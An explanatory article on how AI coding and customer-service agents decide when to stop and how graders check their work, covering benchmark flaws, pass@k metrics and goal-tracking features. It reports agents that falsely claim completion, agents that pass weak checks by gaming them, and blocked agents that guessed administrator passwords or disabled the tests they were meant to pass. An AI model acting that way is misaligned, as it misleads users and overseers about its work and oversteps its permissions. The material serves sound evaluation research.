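# Machine-checkable success criteria as stopping conditions and graders for AI agents

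## Agents, checks and grades

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to complete a task. It runs commands, edits files, queries databases or clicks through websites, and each result feeds into its next step. The loop needs a stopping condition, and the work needs a grader to determine whether it succeeded. A machine-checkable success criterion is a statement of what must be true for the task to count as done, written so that a program can test it.

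Programmers used machine-checkable success criteria on their own work long before they had AI agents. In test-driven development, a team turns its requirements into tests before anyone writes the program, and the program succeeds when it passes them. The programmer uses the tests to decide when to stop, and the team uses them to decide whether to accept the work. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) cites test-driven development in support of grading AI-written code by tests. An AI agent can run the same tests many times within minutes, so using them for both purposes is convenient. Whether it is also sound depends on what the tests cover and how the agent uses them.

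### One run, step by step

In an example adapted from Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent has to fix a security hole in a web application's login function, which lets in anyone who leaves the password field empty. One of two tests submits an empty password, a string with no characters. The other submits a null password, meaning no value at all, which many programming languages treat differently from an empty string. Each test passes if the function refuses the login.

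The harness, which is the software around the model, puts the user's request and descriptions of the available tools into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model produces text and cannot open a file or run a program by itself. Some of its text takes the form of a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to execute something.

In the first turn, the model requests the test command. The harness runs it and appends the output, which shows two failures, to the conversation. In the second turn, the model requests the source file, and the harness returns its contents. In the third, the model sends an edit that adds a line rejecting empty-string passwords, and requests the tests again. The empty-password test now passes, but the null-password test still fails because a missing value does not equal an empty string. In the fourth turn, the model widens the condition to cover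 both cases and reruns the tests, and both pass. It then writes a message to the user ("Fixed the login bug, both tests pass now") with no tool call, so the harness ends the loop.

Anthropic's developer documentation page *How the agent loop works* traces a very similar session. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same mechanism in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness keeps querying the model and executing its tool calls until the model writes to the user instead. Bolin adds that this last message may be a follow-up question, so the loop can end even when the agent does not consider the task finished.

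The run produces a transcript and an outcome. The transcript is the full record of messages, tool calls and tool outputs. The outcome is the final state of the environment, in this case the edited source file and the way the login function now behaves. If the run is part of an evaluation, a grader then assigns the score that the evaluator reports. The grader could be the same two tests, run again on the final code, or something the agent never encountered while it worked. Either way, the score measures the model and the harness together, since a poorly designed harness can make a good model perform worse.

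### Stopping and finishing

A stopping rule is the condition under which the harness ends the run. In the login run, the rule was to stop when the model produced a message without a tool call. The harness that Anthropic documents can also cap the number of tool-using turns or the money spent, but neither cap applies by default. A cap of two turns would have ended the login run before the first edit.

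When the loop ends, this harness labels the result. It has separate error labels for a turn limit, a budget limit and a technical breakdown, and it uses the label "success" when the model finishes normally. It would also use "success" if the agent wrote its closing message with the security hole still open.

Other harnesses require a more explicit signal. Models sometimes write that they will call a tool but then don't call it, which ends the run if the harness stops whenever there is no tool call. *ReAct Agent*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation toolkit, describes a loop that runs until the agent calls a dedicated submit tool. If the agent stops calling tools without submitting, the harness sends a message telling it to continue, or to submit if it has finished.

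Even so, reaching the goal and stopping are separate events. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) examines embodied agents, which navigate and act in a space. Some agents reported success after partial progress or none, while others reached the goal and kept going. InternVL3.5-38B brought its surroundings into the required state in 399 episodes, but in 201 of them it failed to end with a report, mostly issuing more navigation commands instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to report success after reaching the goal in only 4 episodes. The login agent could make either mistake. It could announce a fix after the third turn, with one test still failing, or it could fix both cases and then keep rewriting the file until it broke something.

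### What the agent claims and what is true

A flight-booking agent may end its transcript with "Your flight has been booked" even if it did not make a reservation. Anthropic defines the outcome as whether a reservation exists in the database.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing agents, in which agents handle simulated customers of a shop and an airline. At the end of each conversation, a program compares the database with the one correct final state and checks the agent's replies for required information, such as a refund amount. Each check scores 0 or 1 and the program multiplies the two scores, so an agent that answers politely and completely still scores 0 if the refund never went through.

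Mismatches of this kind are common among failed runs. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) uses the term "false success" for a claim of completion that the state of the environment contradicts. On AppWorld, a suite of tasks in personal apps, false success made up 75.8% of the failures of agents designed to signal completion explicitly. The share is high partly because these agents end their runs with the signal, so most of their failures include it too. The signal is therefore poor evidence of success. Developers have begun to measure the problem. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic's system cards for the Claude 5 models (the reports that accompany a release) include a score for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among misaligned behaviors.

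### How a check can be wrong

The obvious remedy is to ignore the claim and test the outcome. The assessment then depends on the check, the procedure used to decide whether the success criterion holds.

The website owner's real requirement for the login function is that it lets customers in and keeps strangers out. The success criterion, that the function rejects empty and null passwords, captures only part of this requirement. The check is the pair of tests. If the agent rewrites the function to reject every password, both tests pass, but no customer can log in. This is a false pass, meaning that the check accepts work that does not meet the real requirement. A false fail occurs when the check rejects a correct repair, for example because the function answers an empty password with "Invalid credentials" and the test requires the words "Password required".

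False fails turn up in well-known benchmarks. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, partly because the grader marked "96.12" wrong when it expected "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after researchers fixed that and other faults and also gave the model a less restrictive harness, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the grader alone. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) kept only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found flawed answer keys or ambiguous instructions in the other 24. Accuracy on the cleaned set was higher for every model tested.

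False passes are harder to notice because people rarely look for faults in a success. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a full score on τ-bench may be necessary but not sufficient for a good episode. For example, an agent can violate the shop's policy by processing a return without first getting the customer's explicit consent, and still leave the database correct. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed its work to a branch and reported "Done". It was supposed to update a pull request (a proposal to merge code into a project), but the pull request tracked a different branch, so the push did not update it.

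In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents extend software over successive stages, the tests that agents wrote themselves passed at the end of 73.8% of stages. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the benchmark's hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages, so a pass on the agent's own tests carried almost no information. The login tests are better evidence because someone other than the agent wrote them, but there are only two of them.

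Anthropic sorts graders into three types. A code grader is a program, such as a test suite or a database comparison. It is fast and repeatable but tends to reject valid work that its author did not foresee. A model grader is a language model that judges the work, often against a written list of criteria. It can handle open-ended tasks, but its verdicts on the same work can vary. A human grader is a person, ideally an expert. Human graders are slow and expensive, but their judgment is the usual standard for calibrating model graders. One task can use several graders. For example, Anthropic's version of the login task adds a model's assessment of the code quality and a search of the security log for a record of the blocked attempt to the two tests.

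### One run is not enough

Agents behave differently from run to run, even on the same task, so evaluators repeat each task several times. Three measures are standard for summarizing the results. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed.

Suppose that the login agent succeeds in 75% of its attempts and that the attempts are independent. The probability that three attempts all fail is 0.25³, or about 1.6%, so pass@3 is about 98.4%. The probability that all three succeed is 0.75³, so pass^3 is about 42%. The gap between the two measures grows with more attempts.

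| Attempts (k) | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 98.4% | 42.2% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 5.6% |

In practice nobody knows the 75%, and the evaluator has to estimate from a limited number of runs. Say the agent attempts the login task four times and succeeds three times. Four runs make six possible pairs. In three of the pairs both runs succeeded, so the estimate of pass^2 is 3/6, or 50%. Every pair contains at least one success, so the estimate of pass@2 is 100%. For n runs with c successes the general formulas are

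pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The evaluator computes the value for each task and averages over tasks. Chen and colleagues, who took pass@k from earlier work and supplied this estimator for it, show that the tempting shortcut of putting the observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives a biased answer. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k.

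An average success rate can hide large differences between tasks. In the τ-bench experiments, GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8, the chance of solving a task eight times in a row, was about 25%. If every task had carried the same 61% chance, pass^8 would have been only about 2%. So the agent must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely.

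Newer models have not closed the gap between solving a task once and solving it every time. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each model five times on every task in τ-bench's cleaned airline set and in GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. Outcome consistency stayed low for all of them, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

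The right measure depends on who can tell a good attempt from a bad one. An airline's customer gets one attempt and needs it to work, so pass^k is closer to what the airline cares about. Pass@k suits a programmer who can generate ten candidate repairs and keep one that works, but it assumes there is a way to identify that one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this when they describe pass@k as scoring the best of k samples, chosen by an oracle that already knows the unit tests.

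An agent that can run the tests while it works has such an oracle. The toolkit that UK AISI documents lets an evaluator allow several attempts. The harness then applies the task's main scorer to each submission and lets the agent continue if the answer is wrong. This makes the scorer a shared criterion, a single check that serves as both stopping rule and grader. On the login task, the harness would run the two tests at every submission and send the agent back to work if either failed. Once both passed, the harness would end the run and the evaluator would record a success based on the same results. This raises the question of whether the tests that decide when the agent stops should also decide whether it succeeded.

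## What makes a success criterion machine-checkable

Whether one set of tests can both stop an agent and grade it depends on what a test can establish. A program can test a success criterion only if it can determine a yes-or-no answer from what it can observe. A check is a function that takes the evidence from a run and returns pass or fail. The evidence can include the transcript and the state of the environment before and after the run.

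*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) shows that several benchmarks differ in the evidence they give their checks. On τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, the check receives the conversation and the database before and after it. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, the check receives only the files that remain at the end, so only traces in those files can show how the agent reached its result. *Veritas* also allows a third result, "no verdict", because a check can crash or fail to run.

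### Precise, measurable and correct

It is easy to confuse "machine-checkable" with "precise", "measurable" or "correct", but a criterion can have any of these properties without the others.

A precise criterion may still not be machine-checkable. No general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether "the login function eventually returns a result, whatever anyone types" is true. Running the function only covers the inputs tried, though a formal proof can sometimes cover all inputs for a particular program. A machine also can't check "the person who typed the password was the account holder" when the environment doesn't record who typed it.

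The website's owner can survey customers to measure how easy they find the login page to use, but a program that runs when the agent stops has no access to their opinions. The program can measure response time directly, but it can't grade a reading of 180 milliseconds as a pass or a fail until the owner sets a limit.

Suppose an owner wants a login function that lets customers in and keeps strangers out. No program can compute whether the function meets that goal as stated. A program can check that the function refuses an empty password, but that condition isn't a correct statement of what the owner wants. Writing a check means translating the owner's goal into conditions a program can test. False passes occur when the translation leaves out part of the goal, and false fails occur when it adds requirements the owner didn't intend.

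### What each kind of code check reads

| Kind of check | What it reads | Example for the login task | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-to-pass test | Behaviour that was broken before | The function refuses an empty password | Damage elsewhere in the program |
| Pass-to-pass test | Behaviour that already worked | The correct password still works | Whether the agent fixed anything |
| State check | Database or files after the run | The security log records the blocked attempt | How the agent got there |
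| Exact match | The text of an answer | The reply gives the name of the faulty file | Right answers in another form |
| Static analysis | Source code, without running it | A scanner finds no insecure code patterns | Whether the login works |
| Numeric threshold | A measurement | The function answers within 200 milliseconds | Everything the number leaves out |

The names "fail-to-pass" and "pass-to-pass" come from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from resolved issues in 12 open-source Python projects. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and pass once the issue is fixed. Pass-to-pass tests pass before and after the fix, and they guard against a repair that breaks something else. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) points out that SWE-bench runs only the test files that the human developers changed when they fixed the issue, so a repair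 can pass even if it breaks a feature that the project's other test files cover.

State checks suit agents because they accept any route to the right result, but whoever writes the check has to describe that result well. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) give three conditions. The check should accept every end state that counts as success, it should also cover parts of the environment that the agent had no reason to change, and the required change should be too complex for an agent to produce by accident. CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack vulnerable websites, did not originally meet all three. One type of attack works by making the database pause, and the check searched the database log for the word SLEEP without confirming that the database had run the command. An agent could pass by putting the word anywhere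 in its query. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this inflated measured performance by 32.5%.

Exact matching has a strict and a loose form. If the whole reply must equal the stored answer, the check rejects correct answers that are worded differently. If the reply only has to contain the answer, "not 42" passes when the answer is "42", and so does a reply that lists every number from 1 to 100. In a few τ-bench tasks, an agent could pass by pasting the entire database into its reply.

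Static analysis checks for style violations, type errors and known security mistakes. Anthropic's version of the login task runs three such tools alongside the tests. These tools can find problems on lines that no test executes, but code that passes all three can still let unauthorized users log in.

A threshold turns a measurement into a pass or fail result. Thresholds can also combine several graders into one result, either by requiring every grader to pass or by requiring a weighted total to reach a set score. A weighted total would be risky on the login task because high marks for code quality could offset a security hole.

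### Tests sample the required behaviour

Some checks capture the whole requirement. For example, a program can confirm that a list of numbers was sorted correctly by checking that the output is in order and contains the same numbers as the input. Most software has no such complete check, so to test it, someone has to know the right output for each input. Software engineers call whatever supplies that knowledge an oracle, and the difficulty of obtaining one is the test oracle problem, which Barr and colleagues surveyed in 2015. In practice, whoever writes the tests works out the right outputs for some inputs and leaves the rest untested.

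Wang, Pradel and Liu describe an incorrect repair that passed its tests because of such a gap. SymPy, a Python library for algebra, rejects geometric points with imaginary coordinates. In one mode it also rejected ordinary points, with the same error message. An AI tool fixed this by turning off the check in that mode. Ordinary points then worked and the benchmark's tests passed, but the library no longer rejected imaginary coordinates in that mode, and no test tried one. The human developers had corrected the faulty comparison inside the check, so their version still rejected imaginary coordinates.

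More tests can cover more of the behaviour a task requires, but not necessarily all of it. In *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026), the specification was a complete working program, and a suite of 222 tests still covered only part of the required behaviour.

Fuzz testing, an alternative to picking inputs by hand, generates inputs at random and compares the output with that of a trusted program. The trusted program can supply the expected output for any input, but the test covers only the kinds of input the generator produces. KernelBench, which grades code for graphics processors, varied the numbers in its inputs but not the inputs' shape or layout in memory. Zhu and colleagues found that this limited variation overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points.

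### Building a grader for the login task

The two original login tests check too little, because a function that refuses every password passes both. A fuller criterion requires the repaired function to refuse empty, null and wrong passwords and accept the right one, which gives the grader four tests. The empty and null password cases are fail-to-pass, and the wrong and right password cases are pass-to-pass.

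Next, the author writes a reference solution, which is a repair they know works, and runs the grader on it. Anthropic recommends this for every task because it shows that the task is solvable and the graders are set up properly. The author then writes repairs that should fail, including one that does nothing.

| Candidate repair | Right verdict | Two original tests | All four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
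| Reference solution | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| No change to the code | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Refuses the empty string but not null | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Refuses null but not the empty string | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Refuses every password | Fail | **Pass** | Fail |
| Accepts any password except empty or null | Fail | **Pass** | Fail |

The last candidate is worse than the original bug, since it lets anyone log in with any password. It passes the original tests because none of them uses a wrong password.

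Zhang and colleagues put the official graders of existing benchmarks through a similar procedure before relying on their verdicts. They run reference solutions and wrong candidates, then delete one check from a grader and see whether any candidate's verdict changes. On the login task, deleting the null-password test would let the repair that handles only the empty string pass. Each of the other three tests has a wrong candidate that it alone catches. If deleting a test changed no verdict, either the test would be redundant or the author would have missed a way to get the task wrong. Zhang and colleagues also settle surprising verdicts by hand and repeat each grading three times to see whether the results agree.

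Incorrect repairs show when a grader is too lenient, but testing whether it is too strict takes correct repairs that differ from the reference. For example, one might put the condition in a separate function, and another might word its error message differently. If the grader rejects either one, it is checking for a requirement that isn't in the task.

Anthropic's login example shows how easily graders can add requirements the task doesn't state. One grader checks the security log and would fail a correct repair that writes nothing there, which is unfair unless the task description asks for a log entry. Another requires the agent to use particular tools to read files, edit them and run tests, so it would fail an agent that edited the file through a shell command. Anthropic includes these graders to show the range available, and says that in practice coding evaluations mostly rely on unit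 tests and a rubric for code quality.

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, propose a thought experiment for finding requirements that the task description leaves out. If five competent developers were given the description without the tests, and most of them would write something the tests reject, the task is at fault. A very hard task can still pass this check, as long as the developers would know what to aim for. Results from real runs also help. According to Anthropic, when a frontier model fails all of a hundred attempts, the task is usually broken.

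### Rules for checks that a model writes

Most tasks people give agents don't come with a grader, and writing graders by hand is slow. In Zhang and colleagues' system, Veritas, a coding agent writes the check. It sees the task and the starting environment, but no reference solution, official tests or attempts at the task. It can't try its check on candidates, as the login author did, so Zhang and colleagues give it nine written rules instead.

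The rules fall into three groups. First, the check should judge the outcomes the task requires and ignore implementation details the task leaves open. Second, it should fail a candidate that does nothing or only claims success, pass a correct candidate that looks different from the expected one, and be as loose as it can be while still distinguishing correct work from incorrect work. For example, it should test for an error's type, not its exact message. Third, the agent must always deliver a file and confirm that it loads. The login grader needed similar rules, except for those on delivery.

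Veritas also tells the agent what evidence the check will receive. Where the database and the conversation both bear on a requirement, the database takes precedence. If none of the evidence can show whether a requirement holds, the agent must mark it as unchecked. On one τ²-bench task, an ordinary coding agent wrote a check that accepted a run because a date of birth appeared in the conversation, although the database held no record of identity verification. Veritas's check rejected the run.

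The third component is a library of 19,603 rules from finance, law, airlines and banking. A refund task, for instance, may require the customer's confirmation first, even if only the company's policy mentions this. Checks based on the library are consistent with the principle that a grader shouldn't check for unstated requirements if the agent under test also has the policy. Otherwise, they could fail an agent for breaking a rule it had no way of knowing.

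To measure quality, Zhang and colleagues compared the generated verdicts with official ones that had survived their screening. They used Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of matching verdicts and p_e is the share expected by chance. If 60% of the candidates officially pass, a check that passes everything matches the official verdict 60% of the time, but its κ is 0. Perfect agreement gives a κ of 1. Missing verdicts count as errors.

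On τ²-bench, Veritas scored 0.79, and the best of seven ordinary coding harnesses scored 0.73 with the same model. When Zhang and colleagues removed the nine rules and kept the other two components, the score fell to 0.25, well below the 0.56 of the harness Veritas is built on, which has none of the three. Knowing more about the task led the agent to write more checks, and the extra checks rejected correct work. Zhang and colleagues ran most configurations only once and constructed most of the candidates themselves, so the small lead over other harnesses is weak evidence, but the drop without the rules is much harder to attribute to chance.

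Even with the rules, the generated checks were too strict, accepting only 45% of the reference solutions on Terminal-Bench. Official graders were more often too lenient and accepted wrong work.

### How often published graders are wrong

SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench, is among the most closely examined benchmarks. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems and keeping 500. The reviewers looked for unfair tests and vague descriptions, so the subset should have had unusually few of either.

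OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review, of 138 problems that the company's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required specific implementation details. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task never mentions, so a working fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that the description left out. One task described a single bug in SymPy, but its tests came from a change that fixed three.

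The 59.4% applies to problems that a strong model struggled with, which are likely to be faulty more often than the rest. If all the problems outside the audit are sound, about 82 problems are faulty, or 16% of the benchmark.

Wang, Pradel and Liu looked for the opposite error on the same benchmark. They ran the projects' full test suites on all 877 passing repairs from three AI tools, and 7.8% failed. They then had a language model write tests designed to pass on either the AI's repair or the human one, but not both. These tests showed that 29.6% of the AI repairs behaved differently from the human ones.

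Different behaviour isn't necessarily wrong. The researchers inspected 77 of these repairs by hand and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct. They couldn't decide about the other 51 because the issues didn't specify the behaviour in question, so a stricter test would have had to add a requirement. From this inspection, they estimate that about 11% of passing repairs are wrong, which raises the tools' reported success rates by roughly 6 percentage points.

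Each of these audits can find only one kind of wrong verdict, because one began with failures and the other with passes. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) has the same limit. It audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures, so it can estimate how often those benchmarks reject good work but not how often they accept bad work. A benchmark's overall score could be too high or too low, and a score that looks about right may contain both kinds of error.

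OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, partly because models had seen some of the solutions during training, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation after auditing SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents under human supervision found 200 broken tasks, and engineers who reviewed the same suspect tasks found 249. The engineers were more than twice as likely to report tests that let incomplete work pass.

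The problem extends beyond coding. Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to ten popular agent benchmarks and found that in seven, a passing verdict didn't reliably mean that the agent had completed the task. Seven also had tasks that an agent could pass without the relevant skill, or fail despite having it. On τ-bench, 38% of the airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that allows no changes, and the agent should leave the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing passes all of these tasks and scores higher than an agent built on GPT-4o. Testing the grader with an agent that does nothing would have exposed this flaw. A grader can also become unreliable after release. In OSWorld, where agents operate a desktop computer, 13 of 46 tasks in the Chrome browser had broken because the live websites they relied on had changed.

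In the broadest survey, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to check 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks for mismatches between the instructions, the environment and the grading code. The model flagged a major fault in 25.7% of tasks. The rate was 13.2% in mathematics and 14.1% in coding, but above 40% in medicine and in AI safety. These figures include unclear instructions and broken environments as well as bad graders.

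Human reviewers fully confirmed 73% of a sample of 56 major findings, and 91% at least in part, so the true share of faulty tasks could be lower than 25.7%. But the method also misses faults. It found major ones in only 21 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, far fewer than OpenAI's engineers found in a much smaller sample. These estimates depend heavily on who reviews the tasks and what evidence they have. Cost is no longer much of an obstacle, since this audit cost about $0.60 per task. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports checking 50 complex tasks with five models for less than $15, although experts still have to review the findings.

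In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) examine individual scores instead of tasks. They check whether the benchmark's own grader gives the same verdict when rerun on the saved output, whether the agent computed its answer or just wrote it down, whether its closing claim was true, and whether the result holds over five runs. Of 84 recorded passes on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, 19 met all four conditions. On Terminal-Bench, 42.2% of 180 passes did.

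The other passes weren't necessarily false. A pass fails the audit if nobody can rerun the grader offline, and most of the losses on Terminal-Bench came from agents whose results changed between runs. But some findings do point to the grading itself, such as several cases where the benchmark had recorded a pass and its own grader gave the saved output a score of zero.

### A better answer that failed

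Even a carefully tested check can still give a result that the people relying on it disagree with. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task on τ²-bench after it found a loophole in the airline's policy. Anthropic considered the model's solution better for the customer than the expected one.

The check was flawed by the standard of Zhu and colleagues, which is that a check should accept every end state that counts as success. But an author can list only the outcomes they think of, and a more capable agent will find more of the ones they missed. A reference solution wouldn't have exposed the flaw, because it would have followed the expected route and passed.

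Whether the verdict was wrong also depends on what the agent was supposed to do. It was a false fail if the requirement was to get the customer the best result the policy allowed. But an airline that wanted its agents to respect the purpose of the policy might call the same booking a failure. Someone has to decide which requirement applies before anyone can write a check for it.

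## Using the criterion to decide when the agent stops

Once someone has settled the requirement and written a check for it, a harness can use the check to end the run. Unlike a grader, which can run afterward, a stopping rule has to rely on what has happened so far.

*Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) defines a stopping rule as a function that takes the agent's history h_k after command k and returns "stop" or "continue". The history consists of the task, the agent's own replies and the output of its first k commands. "Stop when the four login tests have passed" is a stopping rule if the agent runs those tests. "Stop at the best version the agent will ever write" isn't, because it depends on the future. "Stop when the held-out tests pass" isn't one either, because nobody runs those tests until the agent has finished.

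Two older fields supply the theory. An anytime algorithm is a program that can return a usable answer whenever someone interrupts it, and researchers describe it by a curve of answer quality against time. Optimal stopping is the branch of probability theory that asks when to stop observing and act. Yang and colleagues treat a coding agent as an anytime algorithm whose current answer is its patch, the set of changes it has made to the code so far. The value of stopping and submitting that patch is

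U = λQ − cost

where Q is 1 if the patch is correct and 0 if it isn't, and λ is what a solved task is worth. Say a correct login repair is worth $50, the current patch has a 90% chance of being right, and ten more commands would raise that to 91% for $1. The extra commands are worth only 50 cents, so the agent should stop. If the repair were worth $200, they would be worth $2 and the agent should continue. In practice the agent knows none of these probabilities, and a passing test is a rough substitute for them.

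### Five ways for a run to end

| Exit | What happened | Example from the login task |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The check returned a pass | All four tests pass |
| Exhausted budget | The run reached a limit on turns, time, tokens or money | The null-password test still fails when the limit arrives |
| Impossible | Nobody could meet the condition | One test demands that the function refuse a password, and another demands that it accept the same one |
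| Blocked | The agent needs something that only someone else can provide | The source file is read-only |
| Interrupted | A person or a technical fault ended the run | The user presses Ctrl+C |

If a harness lacks one of these exits, runs that need it will end through another one. For example, an agent that can't report a blocker can only use up the rest of its budget or claim to have finished.

Running out of budget doesn't show whether an agent's work is right. In its guide to Goals, a feature of the Codex coding agent, OpenAI writes, "Reaching a budget limit is not the same as completing the objective." In the guide's running example, a checkout page has to respond within 120 milliseconds, so an agent that gets the time down from 180 to 135 milliseconds has made progress but hasn't finished. If the harness recorded a success whenever the budget ran out, cutting the budget would produce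 more recorded successes, and people relying on those records would have no reason to look at the unfinished work. At the limit, Codex instructs the agent to stop substantive work, summarize its progress and any blockers, and identify the next useful step. According to a reading of the Codex source code on the blog luna-shi, the harness updates its token and time counts after every tool call, so it can give this instruction as the limit approaches.

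A budget exit doesn't prove failure either, so a harness should store the reason for stopping separately from the grade. Yang and colleagues tested a cap set at the 75th percentile of a model's usual run length. Ending the capped runs without a submission saved 13–21% of the cost but lowered the success rate by 8 to 16 percentage points. Submitting whatever patch existed at the cap saved the same amount and lost at most 4.3 points, so many of the discarded patches had been correct. (These figures predate a correction to the scoring.)

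Agents are bad at recognizing that they are blocked, or at least at acting on it. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, took 102 solvable repair tasks and introduced faults into the environment, such as making the source code read-only. For each run, they marked the step at which the agent had seen enough to know it was stuck. With read-only code, that meant a refused edit plus either a check of who owned the file or a refused attempt to change its permissions. Where only outside help could fix the fault, eight models reached that step in 98.6% of runs, after 7.5 steps on average. They made an average of 38.9 more tool calls after that, and 34.0% of the runs reached the 80-step limit. Some agents guessed administrator passwords or disabled the tests they were supposed to pass. Every unsafe request the researchers detected came after the agent had enough evidence that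 it was stuck.

These agents could already end the run and mark their work as unverified. Adding a dedicated tool for escalating to a human, with instructions on when to use it, still cut the share of runs that exhausted their budget from 34.0% to 6.7%. The share of runs with unsafe requests fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. The tool also led agents to give up too soon in ten runs, where they escalated over a temporary fault that would have cleared after two failed calls. Nine of those runs used GPT-5.6 Terra.

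An agent that can stop by reporting that it is blocked therefore needs a separate criterion for when it has tried enough. For example, according to a copy of a Codex tool description on CSDN, a Chinese developer site, the agent may mark a goal as blocked only when the same obstacle has recurred in at least three consecutive rounds of work and the agent can't make meaningful progress without outside help.

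### Who gives the verdict

In spring 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each gave their coding agents a command called `/goal`. The user states a condition, and the agent keeps working until that condition is met. *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* (Willison, 2026) noted OpenAI's version on 30 April, and gihyo.jp (2026) reported the general release of OpenAI's version on 21 May. Sean Brownell of the software company Sprinklr told VentureBeat that the companies shipped the same command days apart but disagreed about "who gets to declare 'done.'"

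Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* describes how the company's coding agent, Claude Code, uses a separate model to decide when to stop. For the login task, the user might type `/goal all four login tests pass and no test file is modified`. Claude works as usual until it writes a message without a tool call, which is where the login run in the first example ended. Anthropic calls everything up to that message a turn, so one turn can contain many tool calls. Claude Code then sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model, by default a version of Haiku, which returns a verdict and a short reason.

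If the verdict is "not yet met", Claude starts another turn and uses the reason as guidance. If the verdict is "met" or "impossible", Claude Code clears the goal and records it as achieved or failed, respectively. (VentureBeat's report described only two verdicts, done or not done, but the current documentation has all three.) Some technical faults also clear the goal, including a failed login and an exhausted credit balance. The goal stays active after a temporary problem such as an overloaded server.

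The small model that evaluates the condition can't open files or run commands, so it judges only what appears in the conversation. "All four login tests pass" works as a condition because Claude runs the tests and their output appears in the conversation. If Claude never runs them, the evaluator can rely only on what Claude says about them.

Anthropic suggests limiting the length of a Claude Code run by adding a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns" to the condition. Read literally, "all tests pass or stop after 20 turns" is true after 20 turns even if tests fail, and the documentation doesn't specify which verdict the evaluator should then return. If the evaluator returns "met", Claude Code records the goal as achieved even if the run only ran out of turns. Reading the evaluator's reasons can help anyone counting achieved goals tell these runs from successful ones.

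A user who wants a program to decide when Claude stops can write a Stop hook, which Claude Code runs whenever Claude finishes responding. Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* explains that the hook can be a script that runs the tests. If the script exits with code 0, Claude may stop. If it exits with code 2, Claude has to continue and receives the script's error message as feedback. For most kinds of hook, any other code is treated as an error in the hook and doesn't block anything. Test programs commonly report failures with code 1, so a script that exits with the same code could let Claude stop while tests are failing.

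A Stop hook that never allows a stop could keep the agent running indefinitely, so Claude Code overrides the hook if it blocks eight times in a row without a tool call from Claude in between. Stop hooks don't run when the user interrupts, so they don't check interrupted runs.

In Codex, the working agent decides whether its goal is complete. When a round of work ends and no user input is waiting, the harness checks that the goal is active and within budget, then prompts the agent to continue. The prompt requires the agent to compare the objective with concrete evidence, such as changed files, test results and benchmark output, before it marks the goal complete. The agent can mark the goal complete if the evidence supports it, but only the user or the system can pause, resume or clear it. If the agent makes no tool call in an automatic round, the harness holds back the next one so that the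 loop doesn't keep repeating without any action.

OpenAI's guide says that a belief that the work is probably done isn't enough reason to stop. But the audit seems to be mostly an instruction to the same model that did the work, since Willison found that the feature relied mainly on two prompts injected at the end of a turn. OpenAI's shorter introduction, *Follow a goal*, is looser and says that Codex stops when it is "confident it has reached the stopping condition".

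| Who decides | Where | Basis for the verdict | Can it run the tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A script | Claude Code, Stop hook | Whatever the script measures | Yes |
| A separate model | Claude Code, `/goal` | The conversation | No |
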